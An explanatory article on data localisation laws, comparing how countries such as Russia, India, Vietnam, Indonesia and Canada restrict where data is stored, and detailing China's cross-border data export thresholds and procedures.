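# Data localisation laws and national differences in technology ethics, with China as the main case

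## What is a data localisation law?

A data localisation law requires organisations to store or process certain data inside a country. The data may be a company's accounts, a bank's payment records, patient files or everything a ministry holds. Some of these laws let organisations send copies abroad once they have met the local requirement, while others forbid any copy to leave. China has one of the most elaborate systems, and firms there need official clearance to export several kinds of data. As countries adopted these laws, governments and scholars were also setting out what they consider acceptable in research and technology, especially AI. China has gone further than most in this area too, by making some of its ethics rules binding.

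Scholars disagree about whether the term "data localisation" covers rules that don't say where data must be stored but make it hard to send abroad. The law scholars Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê, writing in 2015, counted any measure that encumbers the movement of data across a border, including a duty to get people's consent first or a tax on data exports. *Restrictions to Cross-Border Data Flows*, from the Brussels trade think tank ECIPE, also groups storage orders with export conditions, since both raise the cost of sending data and can lead to it staying in the country. Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023), in *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), count only explicit requirements to store or process data within the territory. They argue that counting indirect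 effects would mean guessing which laws have them, and that even a high tariff might qualify if it led a foreign firm to build its facilities inside the country. Svantesson (2020), in *Data localisation trends and challenges*, takes a middle position. His definition includes indirect requirements, but he holds that the conditions privacy laws traditionally impose on transfers do not necessarily amount to localisation.

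The narrow definition leaves out some real pressure on firms, but it separates localisation laws from transfer restrictions, which work differently. A transfer restriction lets data go abroad only if the sender meets stated conditions, and does not specify where the original must stay. According to an OECD restatement of the 2023 work, localisation laws mostly apply to specific sectors such as banking, telecommunications and government, while transfer restrictions tend to cover the whole economy through privacy law. At the extreme, the two have the same effect. A complete ban on transfer means the data can be kept only in the home country, and an order to store and process data only at home amounts to a ban on transfer.

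### The OECD's typology

Del Giovane and colleagues found close to a hundred data localisation laws and regulations in 40 countries by early 2023. They sort them by what an organisation may still do with the data.

| Category | What the law demands | Sending data abroad | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: access | Access for the authorities, wherever the data sits | Free | Denmark's bookkeeping law as of 2015 |
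| 1: local copy | Storage in the country | Free | Sweden's Accounting Act, under which accounts stay in Sweden for seven years |
| 2: conditional export | Storage and processing in the country | Allowed on conditions that the law spells out | Australia's law on electronic health records |
| 3: export ban | Storage and processing in the country | Forbidden, or allowed only case by case | Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 |

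The table includes access rules because they can replace localisation laws, although strictly speaking they are not localisation laws themselves. Until 2015, Denmark required firms to keep their accounts in the country and set conditions for moving them out. It then dropped the location requirement and required only that the authorities be able to access the accounts. Some local-copy rules continue a practice from when records were kept on paper and auditors had to go where they were stored.

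The border between conditional export and an export ban is a matter of judgement, as China's Cybersecurity Law shows. The law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store "important data" in China (roughly, data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or the public interest). They may send it abroad if it passes a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator. Del Giovane and colleagues put the law in Category 3, the strictest, because its definitions are broad and its standard ambiguous, although on paper it looks like conditional export. They find that more than two-thirds of all measures belong in Category 3, but that share depends partly on such judgements, because the category includes both flat prohibitions and permit systems in which the regulator may well say yes.

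### One hospital under each rule

Suppose a hospital wants a cloud firm in another country to analyse its patient records, say to find out which patients are likely to be readmitted.

Under an access rule, a firm may send its records abroad and keep no copy at home, as long as the authorities can obtain them when they are entitled to. Such rules can still impose burdensome conditions. Denmark's law required firms to keep any necessary passwords and system descriptions in the country, and Brazil's rule for banks requires an agreement between the central bank and the foreign supervisor before a bank uses a cloud service abroad.

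Under a local-copy rule, the hospital keeps the records on a server in its own country and sends a duplicate abroad, so it needs a second set of storage. *Data Flows and Data Localisation*, from the Indian research institute ICRIER, calls this "mirroring" and distinguishes a live copy from one that the holder updates from time to time. A local copy helps an inspector who wants to read the records, but it does nothing to keep them secret, because the foreign firm still sees everything it would have seen without the law.

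The effect of a conditional export rule depends on its conditions. Australia's law lets the operator of the national health-record system hold and process records abroad only if they contain no personal or identifying information. A hospital under the same condition would have to remove this information before sending the records, then match the results to its patients itself. In the Canadian province of New Brunswick, public bodies must store and access health information only in Canada, with listed exceptions, one of which is that the patient consents to storage elsewhere. A hospital relying on that exception would have to ask each patient and could send only the records of those who agreed.

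An export ban rules out the hospital's original plan. The hospital can instead hire a domestic firm, or a foreign firm that will do the work in a data centre inside the country. The second option may still fail if the foreign firm's engineers need to log in from their offices abroad, because under rules the CAC issued in 2022, opening or downloading data from abroad counts as an export. If nobody in the country can do the analysis, the hospital must go without it or ask for an exemption. Indonesia's regulation allows an exemption when the storage technology is not available domestically, and a government body decides whether that condition is met.

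If the country had only a transfer restriction and no localisation law, the hospital could keep its records anywhere, provided it met the conditions for sending them abroad. It might, for instance, have to sign a contract that binds the foreign firm to the home country's privacy standards, and make sure that the foreign state's surveillance powers would not make the contract ineffective. Few hospitals employ anyone who could judge that, so it is safer to leave the data where it is.

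Chander (2020), in *Is Data Localization a Solution for Schrems II?*, used the term "soft data localization" for cases where the law makes the alternatives to keeping data at home "legally risky and thus potentially unwise" without banning them. He was responding to a ruling by the European Union's highest court, which had struck down one of the main arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. The court still allowed transfers under standard contracts, but only where the sender could assure protection essentially equivalent to Europe's. It mentioned supplementary safeguards without explaining what they might be. Chander argued that a large company could pay lawyers to study American surveillance law but a small one could not. The day after the ruling, Berlin's data protection authority called on organisations in the city to bring personal data stored in the United States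 back to Europe.

Others expected the same result. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Prominent Theme of Data Localization in Comments to EDPB Guidance* (2021) reviewed the nearly 200 comments that European regulators received on their draft advice about the ruling, and found concern in about a quarter of them that the advice would lead to localisation in practice. These comments were predictions, many presumably from parties with a stake in looser rules, and do not show how many organisations moved their data.

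### Where data sits and whose law reaches it

Data residency is the country in which data is stored. It doesn't require a law, since the large cloud providers let customers confine their data to a chosen region. Data sovereignty is the claim that a state's own law should govern data about its people or from its territory. The Government of Canada's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) describes this in everyday terms as Canadians' information being "handled under Canadian laws". Residency often doesn't secure sovereignty, because a court with power over a company can order it to produce any data it can retrieve, whichever country the data is stored in.

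In 2013 American investigators in a drugs case demanded e-mails that Microsoft held on a server in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court took its side. The government's lawyers, Wall, Blanco and colleagues, then asked the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether an American provider must hand over e-mails within its control even if it has chosen to store them abroad. Congress answered in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act. The provision, now in the U.S. Code, makes control the test by obliging a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether that data is inside or outside the United States.

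A hospital can obey an export ban by keeping its records in a data centre in its own capital, but if an American company runs the centre, an American court can still order that company to produce them. At a French Senate hearing on 10 June 2025, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. Carniaux said he could not, PPC Land reported. The data in question came from the central purchasing body for French schools, town halls and local administrations, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

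Data residency does not guarantee data sovereignty in Canada either. Policy Options (2026) found that, of 201 software tools offering to keep data in the country, one in three has a parent company under American jurisdiction. The Canadian Press' *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts* (2025) describes a federal paper which concedes that Canadian suppliers may also be subject to foreign courts, since a provider must follow the law of every country where it operates. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* argues that American courts consider all of a company's ties to the United States together, which would bring some Canadian firms under their jurisdiction.

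The extent of the risk to the hospital is disputed. Osler, a Canadian law firm, argues that the CLOUD Act creates no surveillance powers or unfettered access, and that nobody has documented a case of a foreign government obtaining a Canadian enterprise's data from a cloud service. The first point seems right about the statute itself, which extends the reach of existing orders without creating a new kind. The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as the Government of Canada noted in a 2018 white paper on cloud services, American law sometimes forbids a provider to tell its customer about an order. Documented cases would therefore be scarce even if governments were obtaining data this way. The same paper named the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which serves intelligence agencies, as the primary risk.

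Data can be protected technically as well as legally. *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, separates the legal demands a provider may face from what the provider can technically do, and a provider cannot hand over data it cannot access. If the hospital encrypts its records and alone holds the keys, a court order to the cloud firm produces only scrambled text. This works well for an archive, but the hospital wanted an analysis, and the Canadian white paper noted that a cloud application ordinarily has to decrypt data before processing it, which leaves a readable copy in the cloud for a time. Isolated hardware may reduce this exposure.

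Governments have drawn opposite conclusions from this. France's national health-data platform, which the state had entrusted to Microsoft, chose the French provider Scaleway in 2026, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The decision concerned whose law the provider answers to, and a rule about server locations alone would not have led to it. British Columbia's law had kept public bodies' personal data in Canada for years, but in 2021 the province removed the most restrictive parts so that those bodies could "use modern tools", according to Mondaq.

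### Technology ethics

Technology ethics is the body of principles and procedures by which people judge whether research or a technology is acceptable. AI ethics is one part of it. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, bases AI ethics on the older ethics of science and technology and describes it as giving societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies". AI ethics in this sense covers whether to accept a technology at all, as well as how to build it better. The Recommendation is voluntary, but ethics review gives such principles some force, because a committee examines a project before and during the work and can refuse or stop it.

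The hospital would have to deal with both data law and technology ethics. Data law determines whether the records may go to the foreign firm. An ethics committee asks whether the hospital should let a machine rank its patients at all, and it might turn down a project that involves no foreigner and breaks no export rule. Both raise the question of who may decide how a country uses data and machines. The UK National Commission for UNESCO likewise reads the Recommendation as a text about "who should be in control of AI technologies". Those who might decide include the patient, the hospital, the company that owns the servers and the state, and countries rank them differently.

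## Where did these laws come from, and how far have they spread?

Governments told firms where to keep their records well before the internet. The two earliest measures on the list that Del Giovane and colleagues compiled for the OECD date from 1967 and 1992. Since then, governments have extended these requirements from business records to websites, personal data, payments and cloud services. About half the measures on the list date from 2015 or later.

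### From domain names to personal data

Kazakhstan adopted an early localisation rule for the internet in April 2005, when its informatisation agency issued regulations for addresses ending in .kz, the country's own domain. According to an analysis by the OSCE, a European security organisation, the authorities could suspend an address if one of its servers was outside Kazakhstan. The suspension began at once and lasted ten days, and an owner who had not fixed the problem by then lost the registration. The rule applied to whoever registered the address, regardless of what the site held. A shop with a .kz address had to use a server in Kazakhstan even if its site showed only its opening hours, while a foreign company with a .com address could hold any amount of data about Kazakhs abroad.

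In September 2010 Kazakhstan's communications ministry ordered all .kz domain names to operate on domestic servers, according to *Kazakhstan*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures. The body that manages the domain told Google about the order in May 2011. Google (2011) objected that it would have to send every search on google.kz to machines inside the country, and it began redirecting visitors to google.com. That October the government switched to a less stringent requirement, according to Global Trade Alert. Kazakhstan's 2013 data protection law contains a localisation clause, and the country has required local storage of all collected personal data since 2016, according to a later OECD review of digital trade rules.

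In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting foreigners' communications on a huge scale, some of them from American internet companies. This gave governments that favoured localisation an argument the public could easily follow. Chander and Le (2014), in *Breaking the Web*, wrote that "legitimate global anxieties over surveillance and security" were serving to justify measures that improved neither privacy nor security.

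Snowden's disclosures probably sped up a movement that was already under way, but it is hard to say how many laws they produced. Brazil's government responded by adding a power to its internet bill to make companies store Brazilians' data in Brazil, but dropped it before the bill passed in 2014. Kazakhstan's domain rules were older than the disclosures. Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler (2025), in *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices*, date the marked rise in restrictions on data transfers from 2010, three years before the disclosures.

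Russia passed its law in July 2014, and it took effect in September 2015. Anyone who collects personal data from Russian citizens must record and store it in a database in Russia. Recording Law's *Data Localization Laws by Country (2026)*, a guide for businesses, says the law applies to foreign as well as Russian organisations, including online shops, social networks and employers. Copies may go abroad if they meet Russia's separate transfer rules, which are lighter for countries that have joined the Council of Europe's data protection convention or that the Russian regulator has approved. A German retailer with customers in Moscow would enter each new customer's details in a Russian database and could then copy them to Germany.

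This is a looser rule than a ban on export, but Russia has enforced it. In November 2016 the regulator blocked the professional network LinkedIn, after a court found that it had not moved Russians' data to Russia. An amendment in force since July 2025 expressly bars organisations from using databases outside the country when they collect citizens' data. In 2023 Russia also required foreign hosting and cloud firms to register with the tax service, open a local office and bank account, and identify their clients, according to the Canadian law professor Michael Geist in *The Global Battle for Data Control* (2026). He took these details from the US government's annual report on foreign trade barriers. LSE IDEAS's *Against the Grain* points out that foreign companies have to rent servers in Russia to comply, which brings income to Russian hosts.

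### Payment data in India, user data in Vietnam

China adopted its Cybersecurity Law in 2016, and two more large Asian countries followed in 2018 with rules of quite different kinds.

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, gave payment companies six months to start storing all their payment data only in India. If part of a payment takes place abroad, as when a customer buys from a foreign shop, they may also keep a copy of the data about that part in the other country. The bank later explained that companies may process a payment abroad, but must then delete the data there and bring it back to India within a day. The rule is stricter than Russia's because it generally forbids companies from keeping a copy abroad. It is also much narrower, since it covers only payment data held by companies that need the central bank's authorisation to operate. The bank can easily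 enforce the rule because it controls that authorisation. In 2021 it barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new customers in India until they complied.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a cybersecurity law in June 2018 that aimed at internet services in general. It required domestic and foreign companies providing telecommunications or online services in Vietnam to store their users' personal data there, along with data about users' relationships and data the users generated. Foreign companies also had to open a local office. The law left the details to the government, which issued them in 2022 and narrowed the duty considerably. Under Decree 53, domestic companies must store the data in Vietnam in every case. A foreign company must do so only if it works in one of ten listed sectors, someone has used its service to break the cybersecurity law, and it has failed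 to comply when the authorities asked for cooperation. It must then keep the data in the country for at least two years. Local storage thus became a penalty for foreign companies that refused to cooperate, and most foreign companies could continue to store data elsewhere.

Vietnam has since added transfer restrictions alongside the storage rule. A data law in force since July 2025 regulates exports of "core" and "important" data, much as China does, and a personal data law in force since January 2026 requires organisations to assess the effects of sending personal data abroad and file the assessment with the authorities. In July 2026 a new cybersecurity law replaced the 2018 one, so a foreign company's storage duties now depend on the new law and its implementing rules. Geist also notes that Vietnam has widened its definition of telecommunications services to include data centres and cloud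 computing, which gives providers abroad further security and notification duties.

By this time similar requirements had appeared in many smaller economies. The OECD's review reports that since 2020 Türkiye has required social networks with more than a million daily users there to keep Turkish users' data in local data centres. *Which Way for Data Localisation in Africa*, by the technology policy research centre CIPESA, found that many African countries require local storage and forbid transfers of personal data unless an authority approves. Some of these laws set very broad tests. Algeria's 2018 data protection law, for example, prohibits transfers likely to harm public security or the country's "vital interests".

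### Why the counts differ

In early 2023, Del Giovane and colleagues counted 96 data localisation measures in force and four in draft. ITIF's *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally, What They Cost* (2021) had already reported 144 measures in 62 countries, up from 67 in 35 countries in 2017. The widest survey is Ferracane and colleagues' database for 2023, which covers 146 countries and sorts restrictions on data transfers into four kinds.

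| Count | Period | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 2021 | Explicit localisation, and rules so burdensome that firms keep data at home | 144 measures in 62 countries |
| Del Giovane and colleagues | Early 2023 | Explicit orders to store or process data at home | 96 in force and 4 drafts, in 40 countries |
| Ferracane and colleagues | 2023 | Localisation rules, with conditional transfer regimes listed separately | 106 bans or local-processing rules, 44 storage rules, 18 infrastructure rules; 141 conditional regimes |

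Del Giovane and colleagues used ITIF's list as one of their sources but counted only explicit requirements, while ITIF also includes soft localisation, which it calls de facto localisation. The fall from 144 to 96 therefore does not mean that countries repealed a third of their laws, and Del Giovane and colleagues found only three measures that governments had revoked. Deciding which rules qualify takes judgement, and ITIF openly opposes localisation. The rise in its figures between 2017 and 2021 probably reflects real growth, though a more thorough search in 2021 would also have raised the total.

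The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows how much the count depends on the definition of localisation. The GDPR does not require data to be stored in Europe, so the OECD does not count it. ITIF thinks it could become the world's largest framework for de facto localisation. Ferracane and colleagues treat laws of this type as conditional regimes. They list countries individually, so the GDPR presumably appears once for each member state. Without the conditional regimes, their total drops from 309 to 168.

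The counts also depend on how many countries each study searched, which probably helps explain why Ferracane and colleagues found more explicit rules than the OECD did. Their figures may still be too low for poorer countries, which, as they point out, do not always publish their regulations online.

More recent figures count different things. López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz (2025), in *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data*, found 124 measures, but these include safeguards and open-data policies that may help data to move. The US trade report of 2026, on Geist's reading, lists more than 30 countries that restrict data or cloud services. The report is a list of American complaints, and it includes a Japanese subsidy for domestic AI computing as well as Russia's storage law. Switzerland is on the list only because it restricts transfers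 to countries with weaker privacy protection.

The OECD's count of explicit localisation rules is the most conservative and the easiest to check, but comparisons between countries are better drawn from the survey by Ferracane and colleagues. They found only 15 countries with no rules on data transfers, while about two-thirds had one or two restrictions. A few had many more, including China with 18, Indonesia with 11, Saudi Arabia with nine and India with eight. Counts don't show how much a given law matters, because a duty to keep tax records counts the same as an order covering a whole country's payments.

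The OECD figures give some idea of how strict the measures are. About seven in ten come from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In those non-member countries, 91% of the measures combine local storage with a ban on export. The share in OECD countries is 35%, and more than half of the measures there only require a copy to be kept at home. Part of this gap may come from the classification, since the strictest category also includes permit systems such as China's. Nearly a third of all measures apply across the whole economy. Finance accounts for about 16%, the public sector for 14% and telecommunications for 11%.

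### Countries that loosened their rules

The totals don't show how far some countries have loosened their rules. Indonesia has reversed much of its early localisation policy. A 2012 regulation required operators of electronic systems for "public services", a term vague enough to cover many private companies, to have a data centre in the country. Regulation 71 of 2019 replaced the 2012 rule. Del Giovane and colleagues describe the new regulation as covering all data, but its storage duty binds only public bodies and those operating systems on their behalf. Private operators may store data abroad as long as the Indonesian authorities can still supervise them and get access. The OECD's label of "export ban" therefore fits Indonesia's public-sector data much better than its private-sector data. Banks and other financial firms are an exception, since their regulator still imposes strict localisation.

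A personal data law followed in 2022. It allows transfers to countries with protection at least equal to Indonesia's. Transfers to other countries require binding safeguards from the sender or, failing that, the person's consent. Companies then waited four years for detailed rules. Juwita (2026), in *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows*, reported in September that Government Regulation 33/2026 had given businesses the clarity on data protection they had long wanted. However, enforcement still depended on the president approving the data protection authority. Until the authority is working, nobody can tell how strictly Indonesia will apply these conditions.

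India retreated further, at least on paper. A 2018 draft privacy bill would have required companies to keep a copy of all personal data in India, and to keep no copies abroad of data that the government declared critical. A revised bill in 2019 limited the copying requirement to sensitive data, such as health and financial records. The government withdrew that bill in 2022. In 2023, parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which instead allows transfers to any country that the government has not restricted.

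The government issued the act's rules in November 2025 but is bringing them into force in stages. In *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*, a September 2026 column for Indian lawyers, Dhumal expected the part on transfers to start around May 2027. The government had not published a list of restricted countries. Some companies were already rewriting their contracts as if the rules applied, which Dhumal thought premature. For now, rules from 2011 govern sensitive personal data. Tampi, in *Data localisation is not a binary question* (August 2026), explains that these permit a transfer if the recipient maintains the same standard of protection and the transfer is either necessary for a contract or made with the person's consent. Tampi adds that, outside finance, Indian data protection law does not require companies to keep all their data in the country.

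India has dropped its general localisation requirement but can still impose specific ones. The payment rule remains in force and will override the more permissive act. In 2025 the telecommunications department imposed new localisation requirements on satellite communications providers. The 2025 rules also let the government bar the largest data holders, and those with the most sensitive data, from sending specified types of personal data abroad.

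Kazakhstan may be the next country to relax its rules. In May 2026 AmCham Kazakhstan (2026), which represents American and other foreign businesses there, welcomed a draft decree that would end mandatory local storage of digital databases and allow most categories of personal data to leave the country. The group had an obvious interest in promoting the decree. Saudi Arabia's cybersecurity authority dropped an explicit duty to host data in the country from its controls for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Digital Trade Integration's *Saudi Arabia*, an entry in the database behind the survey by Ferracane and colleagues, shows that another regulation still requires government data to stay on servers in the kingdom, so the change helps private operators most. After trade talks with the United States, El Salvador began letting firms store credit histories in the cloud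 instead of requiring them to keep the data on site.

Other countries had little localisation to repeal but have still made transfers easier. South Korea amended its privacy law in 2023 to allow more transfers without separate consent, for instance to countries with adequate protection. Uganda's 2019 data protection law lets organisations store data abroad if the receiving country protects it properly. According to the OECD's review, 44 countries introduced or substantially changed their rules on data transfers between 2014 and 2025, with some loosening them and others tightening them. Countries are also still adopting new localisation rules. Bolivia has ordered its public bodies to store non-public government data at home by 2030, and Kenya's 2024 rules impose localisation on providers of critical information infrastructure, including cloud companies.

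### Democracies localise too

Ferracane and colleagues found that countries with more restrictions of all kinds on digital trade tend to score lower on political rights and civil liberties. Democracies also restrict data, and the researchers' database lists seven restrictions on data transfers in South Korea and six in New Zealand.

Democracies mostly reserve strict localisation for health records and government data. Del Giovane and colleagues found only two examples of conditional export in OECD countries, both in health laws, one in Australia and the other in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Under the Australian law, patients can open their own records while abroad, and so can registered healthcare organisations that need them. New Brunswick also makes an exception for certain payments.

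Canada's federal government has proposed stricter rules for its own cloud services. Under a plan from Shared Services Canada, its central IT agency, cloud companies selling to the government would have to process, transmit and store all data only in Canada. They also could not be subject to foreign laws that could force them to hand over data without Canada's written consent. This second condition would exclude many American providers even if their servers were in Canada. The plan was still a proposal when the US trade report listed it in 2026. Alberta has gone ahead with its own procurement, which sets minimum levels of Canadian ownership and bars providers subject to the American CLOUD Act.

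South Korea already enforces a comparable scheme. Its security certification for cloud services sold to public bodies requires Korean encryption, and the systems and the staff who run them must be in Korea. No foreign provider has obtained certification at the middle tier or above, according to Geist's summary of the US report.

The United States has no general localisation law, but it does restrict where some data may go. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits deals that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The threshold depends on the type of data, from more than 100 people for genetic data to more than 10,000 for health data. Above these thresholds, American companies may not sell the data to buyers in those countries or under their control. They may hire vendors there to work on health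 records if they meet the US government's security requirements, but they may not give those vendors access to genetic data even then.

The rule is a transfer restriction, since companies may store the data anywhere outside the six countries. An American hospital could send its records to a cloud firm in Canada, provided the firm was not controlled from one of those countries. Unlike in European privacy law, the destination country's politics matter more than the quality of its data protection, so a company in China could not escape the rule by promising to follow American privacy standards.

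The US government does localise its own data. The Defense Department's standard contract terms require cloud providers to keep its data in the United States or on its premises unless it gives written permission to store the data elsewhere. In October 2023 federal agencies proposed a similar requirement for civilian departments. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies the security of cloud services for federal use, has a "High" level for the most sensitive unclassified data. Under the proposal, providers of services at that level would have to store all government data from those services in the United States or its outlying areas, or on government premises. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, urged the government to reconsider the proposal, warning that other governments would take it as a model.

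## How does China decide which data may leave the country?

Most business data can leave China freely. The state controls exports only of personal data and data it considers important, and it reviews the largest and most sensitive exports individually. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), applies three national laws that set the framework, and has rewritten much of the detailed rules since 2024.

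### The three laws

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, contains the original localisation rule for operators of critical infrastructure, meaning networks in fields such as energy, finance and transport whose failure could seriously harm the country. The rule covers important data and personal data that the operators collect or generate in China, and both need a security assessment before they can go abroad. The legislature amended the law in October 2025, and the changes took effect in January 2026. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the localisation rule is now Article 39 instead of Article 37. The amendments raised fines and added a clause on AI, including its ethics, but did not change the substance of the rule. The translators note that the law treats Hong Kong, Macao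 and Taiwan as abroad for this purpose, so a Shanghai bank that sends customer data to its Hong Kong office is exporting it.

The Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, covers all kinds of data, including factory records and maps that identify nobody. It extends the export controls on important data to companies outside critical infrastructure. Article 2, in SESEC's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), also allows China to pursue those who handle data in other countries in ways that harm its national security, the public interest or its citizens' rights.

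The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, protects information about identifiable people. State bodies, and companies that handle more than a volume set by the CAC, must store in China the personal data they handle. Other companies are free of this localisation rule, but every organisation must meet a legal condition before sending personal data out of the country.

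These laws rest on cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that each state may control the internet and data within its borders without outside interference. Xi Jinping presented it to an international audience at a conference in Wuzhen in December 2015, less than a year before the Cybersecurity Law passed. Article 1 lists safeguarding "cyberspace sovereignty" among the law's purposes. Later articles give the authorities powers based on the doctrine, such as having banned content from abroad blocked and, with the State Council's approval, restricting communications across a whole region.

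The doctrine affects data exports most when a foreign government wants the data. Article 41 of the PIPL, in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), forbids anyone to give personal data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or police force without Chinese approval. An American company with a data centre in Shanghai could receive an order under the CLOUD Act that it cannot obey without breaking Chinese law. Article 42 lets the CAC block personal data transfers to foreign organisations that violate Chinese citizens' data rights or harm national security. Under Article 43, China may respond in kind to countries that discriminate against it in personal data protection.

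Much of the PIPL nonetheless resembles the EU's GDPR. It applies to foreign companies that offer products or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour, much as the GDPR does for people in the EU. People can obtain copies of their data, withdraw their consent and refuse important decisions that are fully automated. The standard contract for exports also has a European counterpart. However, the PIPL does not let companies cite their own "legitimate interests" as a legal ground for using data, which is often the most convenient ground for European companies. It also has no procedure for declaring another country's protection adequate so that data can go there freely. A European company that signs a standard contract judges for itself whether the transfer is safe, but a Chinese company with a large export must ask the government to assess it.

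### Three routes and several exemptions

In April 2025 the CAC confirmed that data which is neither personal nor important can leave China freely, according to DLA Piper's *CAC publishes official Q&As for cross-border data transfer regulation* (2025). For all other data, the procedure depends on the type of data, how many people it concerns and who is sending it. The current thresholds come from rules the CAC issued in March 2024 and apply to transfers that no exemption covers. *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (Hao, 2024) gives the rules in English.

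| What a company has exported since 1 January | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Ordinary personal data of at least 100,000 but fewer than 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal data of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal data of 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
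| Sensitive personal data of 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |
| Any personal data, if the company operates critical infrastructure | Security assessment |

Sensitive data is information that could easily harm people if it leaked, such as health records, financial accounts, biometric data and records of a person's movements. All personal data about children under 14 is sensitive.

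The thresholds used to be much lower. Under the 2022 rules, a company needed an assessment once it had exported ordinary data on 100,000 people since the start of the previous year. A company that handled data on more than a million people needed one to export any personal data.

A company applies for a security assessment through the CAC's provincial office and has to show that the export is necessary. The CAC considers whether the company needs to make the transfer at all, include so many people, and send each field of data. An approval lasts three years, up from two before the 2024 rules, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows* (2024).

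The CAC writes the standard contract, which the company signs with the foreign recipient and files with the local office. For certification, an approved body examines how the company and the recipient handle personal data. Detailed rules for certification came into force only in January 2026, according to Global Law Experts.

Some transfers of personal data need none of these procedures, whatever their volume. A company may send data abroad when it must do so to carry out a contract with the person concerned, such as a flight booking or a payment. It may also send staff data it needs to manage employees across borders, and data needed to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency. Data that a company collected abroad and brought to China for processing can leave again if the company has not added personal or important data from China. The rest of the PIPL still applies, so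 companies must tell people where their data is going.

Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Clarifications on Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025) explains that the CAC interprets these exemptions narrowly. In October 2025 a company asked whether the staff exemption covered employees' identity cards, passports and bank details. According to China Briefing's *China's Cross-Border Data Transfer*, the CAC replied that the exemption covered only data necessary for managing staff, and that whether these items were necessary "should be judged accordingly". The company therefore has to make that judgement itself and bear the risk of getting it wrong.

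### A travel company's data

Suppose a travel company in Shanghai has 3 million customers. It does not operate critical infrastructure, and no regulator has told it that it holds important data. In one year it sends the names and passport numbers of 2 million customers to foreign hotels and airlines, which need them for the bookings. The contract exemption covers these transfers, so none of the 2 million count towards the thresholds.

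The company also wants a marketing firm in Singapore to analyse its customers' names, e-mail addresses and total spending. No customer's trip depends on this analysis, so the exemption does not apply. If the company sends the details of 80,000 customers during the year, it does not have to follow any procedure. For 400,000 it needs a standard contract or certification, and for 1.2 million it has to pass a security assessment. A customer whose details are sent five times counts as one person, and the count starts again each January.

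Sensitive data brings the company under the stricter procedures at much lower numbers. If the company includes bank account details for 6,000 of the 80,000 customers, it needs a standard contract or certification. If it includes them for 12,000, it needs a security assessment, even though the total is below 100,000. The cheapest solution is usually to leave the account details out.

*数据合规案例*, a collection of data compliance cases from the Shenzhen Bureau of Justice, describes a case in which a Guangzhou court made a similar distinction between booking and marketing. A customer surnamed Wang had booked a foreign hotel through an international chain's app, then found that the chain shared guests' details with recipients in many countries. The court held that the chain could send Wang's details abroad for the booking without separate consent, although it should have explained more clearly what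 it did with them. But the chain had also sent data to a company in the United States and Ireland for marketing, which the contract did not require. Doing so without proper notice and separate consent was unlawful.

### Who decides what is important?

A company can't easily tell whether its data is "important" in the legal sense. According to CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026), the definition depends on the harm that a leak or misuse could do, and on the data's sector, the groups or regions it concerns, or its precision and scale. Regional governments and sector regulators use this definition to draw up specific lists of important data, under national coordination.

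Some of these lists are quite specific. A standard for industrial companies covers 20 sectors, from steel to software, according to Conventus Law's *An Overview Of The Developments In China's Data Security*. Under the standard, companies are to inventory their data, pick out whatever meets the criteria and file the result with the regulator. Key process parameters from chemical production and the source code of export-controlled products can qualify. The Beijing municipal government's list for the car industry includes data used to start or unlock vehicles remotely and serious security flaws that are not public.

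Personal data can also count as important if it covers enough people. Guidance that Shanghai issued in 2026 suggests a threshold of more than 10 million people for ordinary data and 1 million for sensitive data, according to China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026). The threshold is 100,000 for records of bank accounts, medical treatment and the like. The travel company could cross that last threshold with records on a small fraction of its customers.

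Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025) describes how the CAC regularly publishes answers to companies' questions, many of them raised through a hotline. In May 2025 the CAC clarified that a company generally does not need an assessment for important data, and will not be punished for exporting it illegally, unless a regulator has notified the company or published the designation. Once notified, the company has two months to apply if it wants to continue the export. In October the CAC ruled out extensions. It answered three more questions in July 2026, which MLex's *China clarifies cross-border data rules in push for regulatory certainty* (2026) interprets as a shift from building the system to making it predictable.

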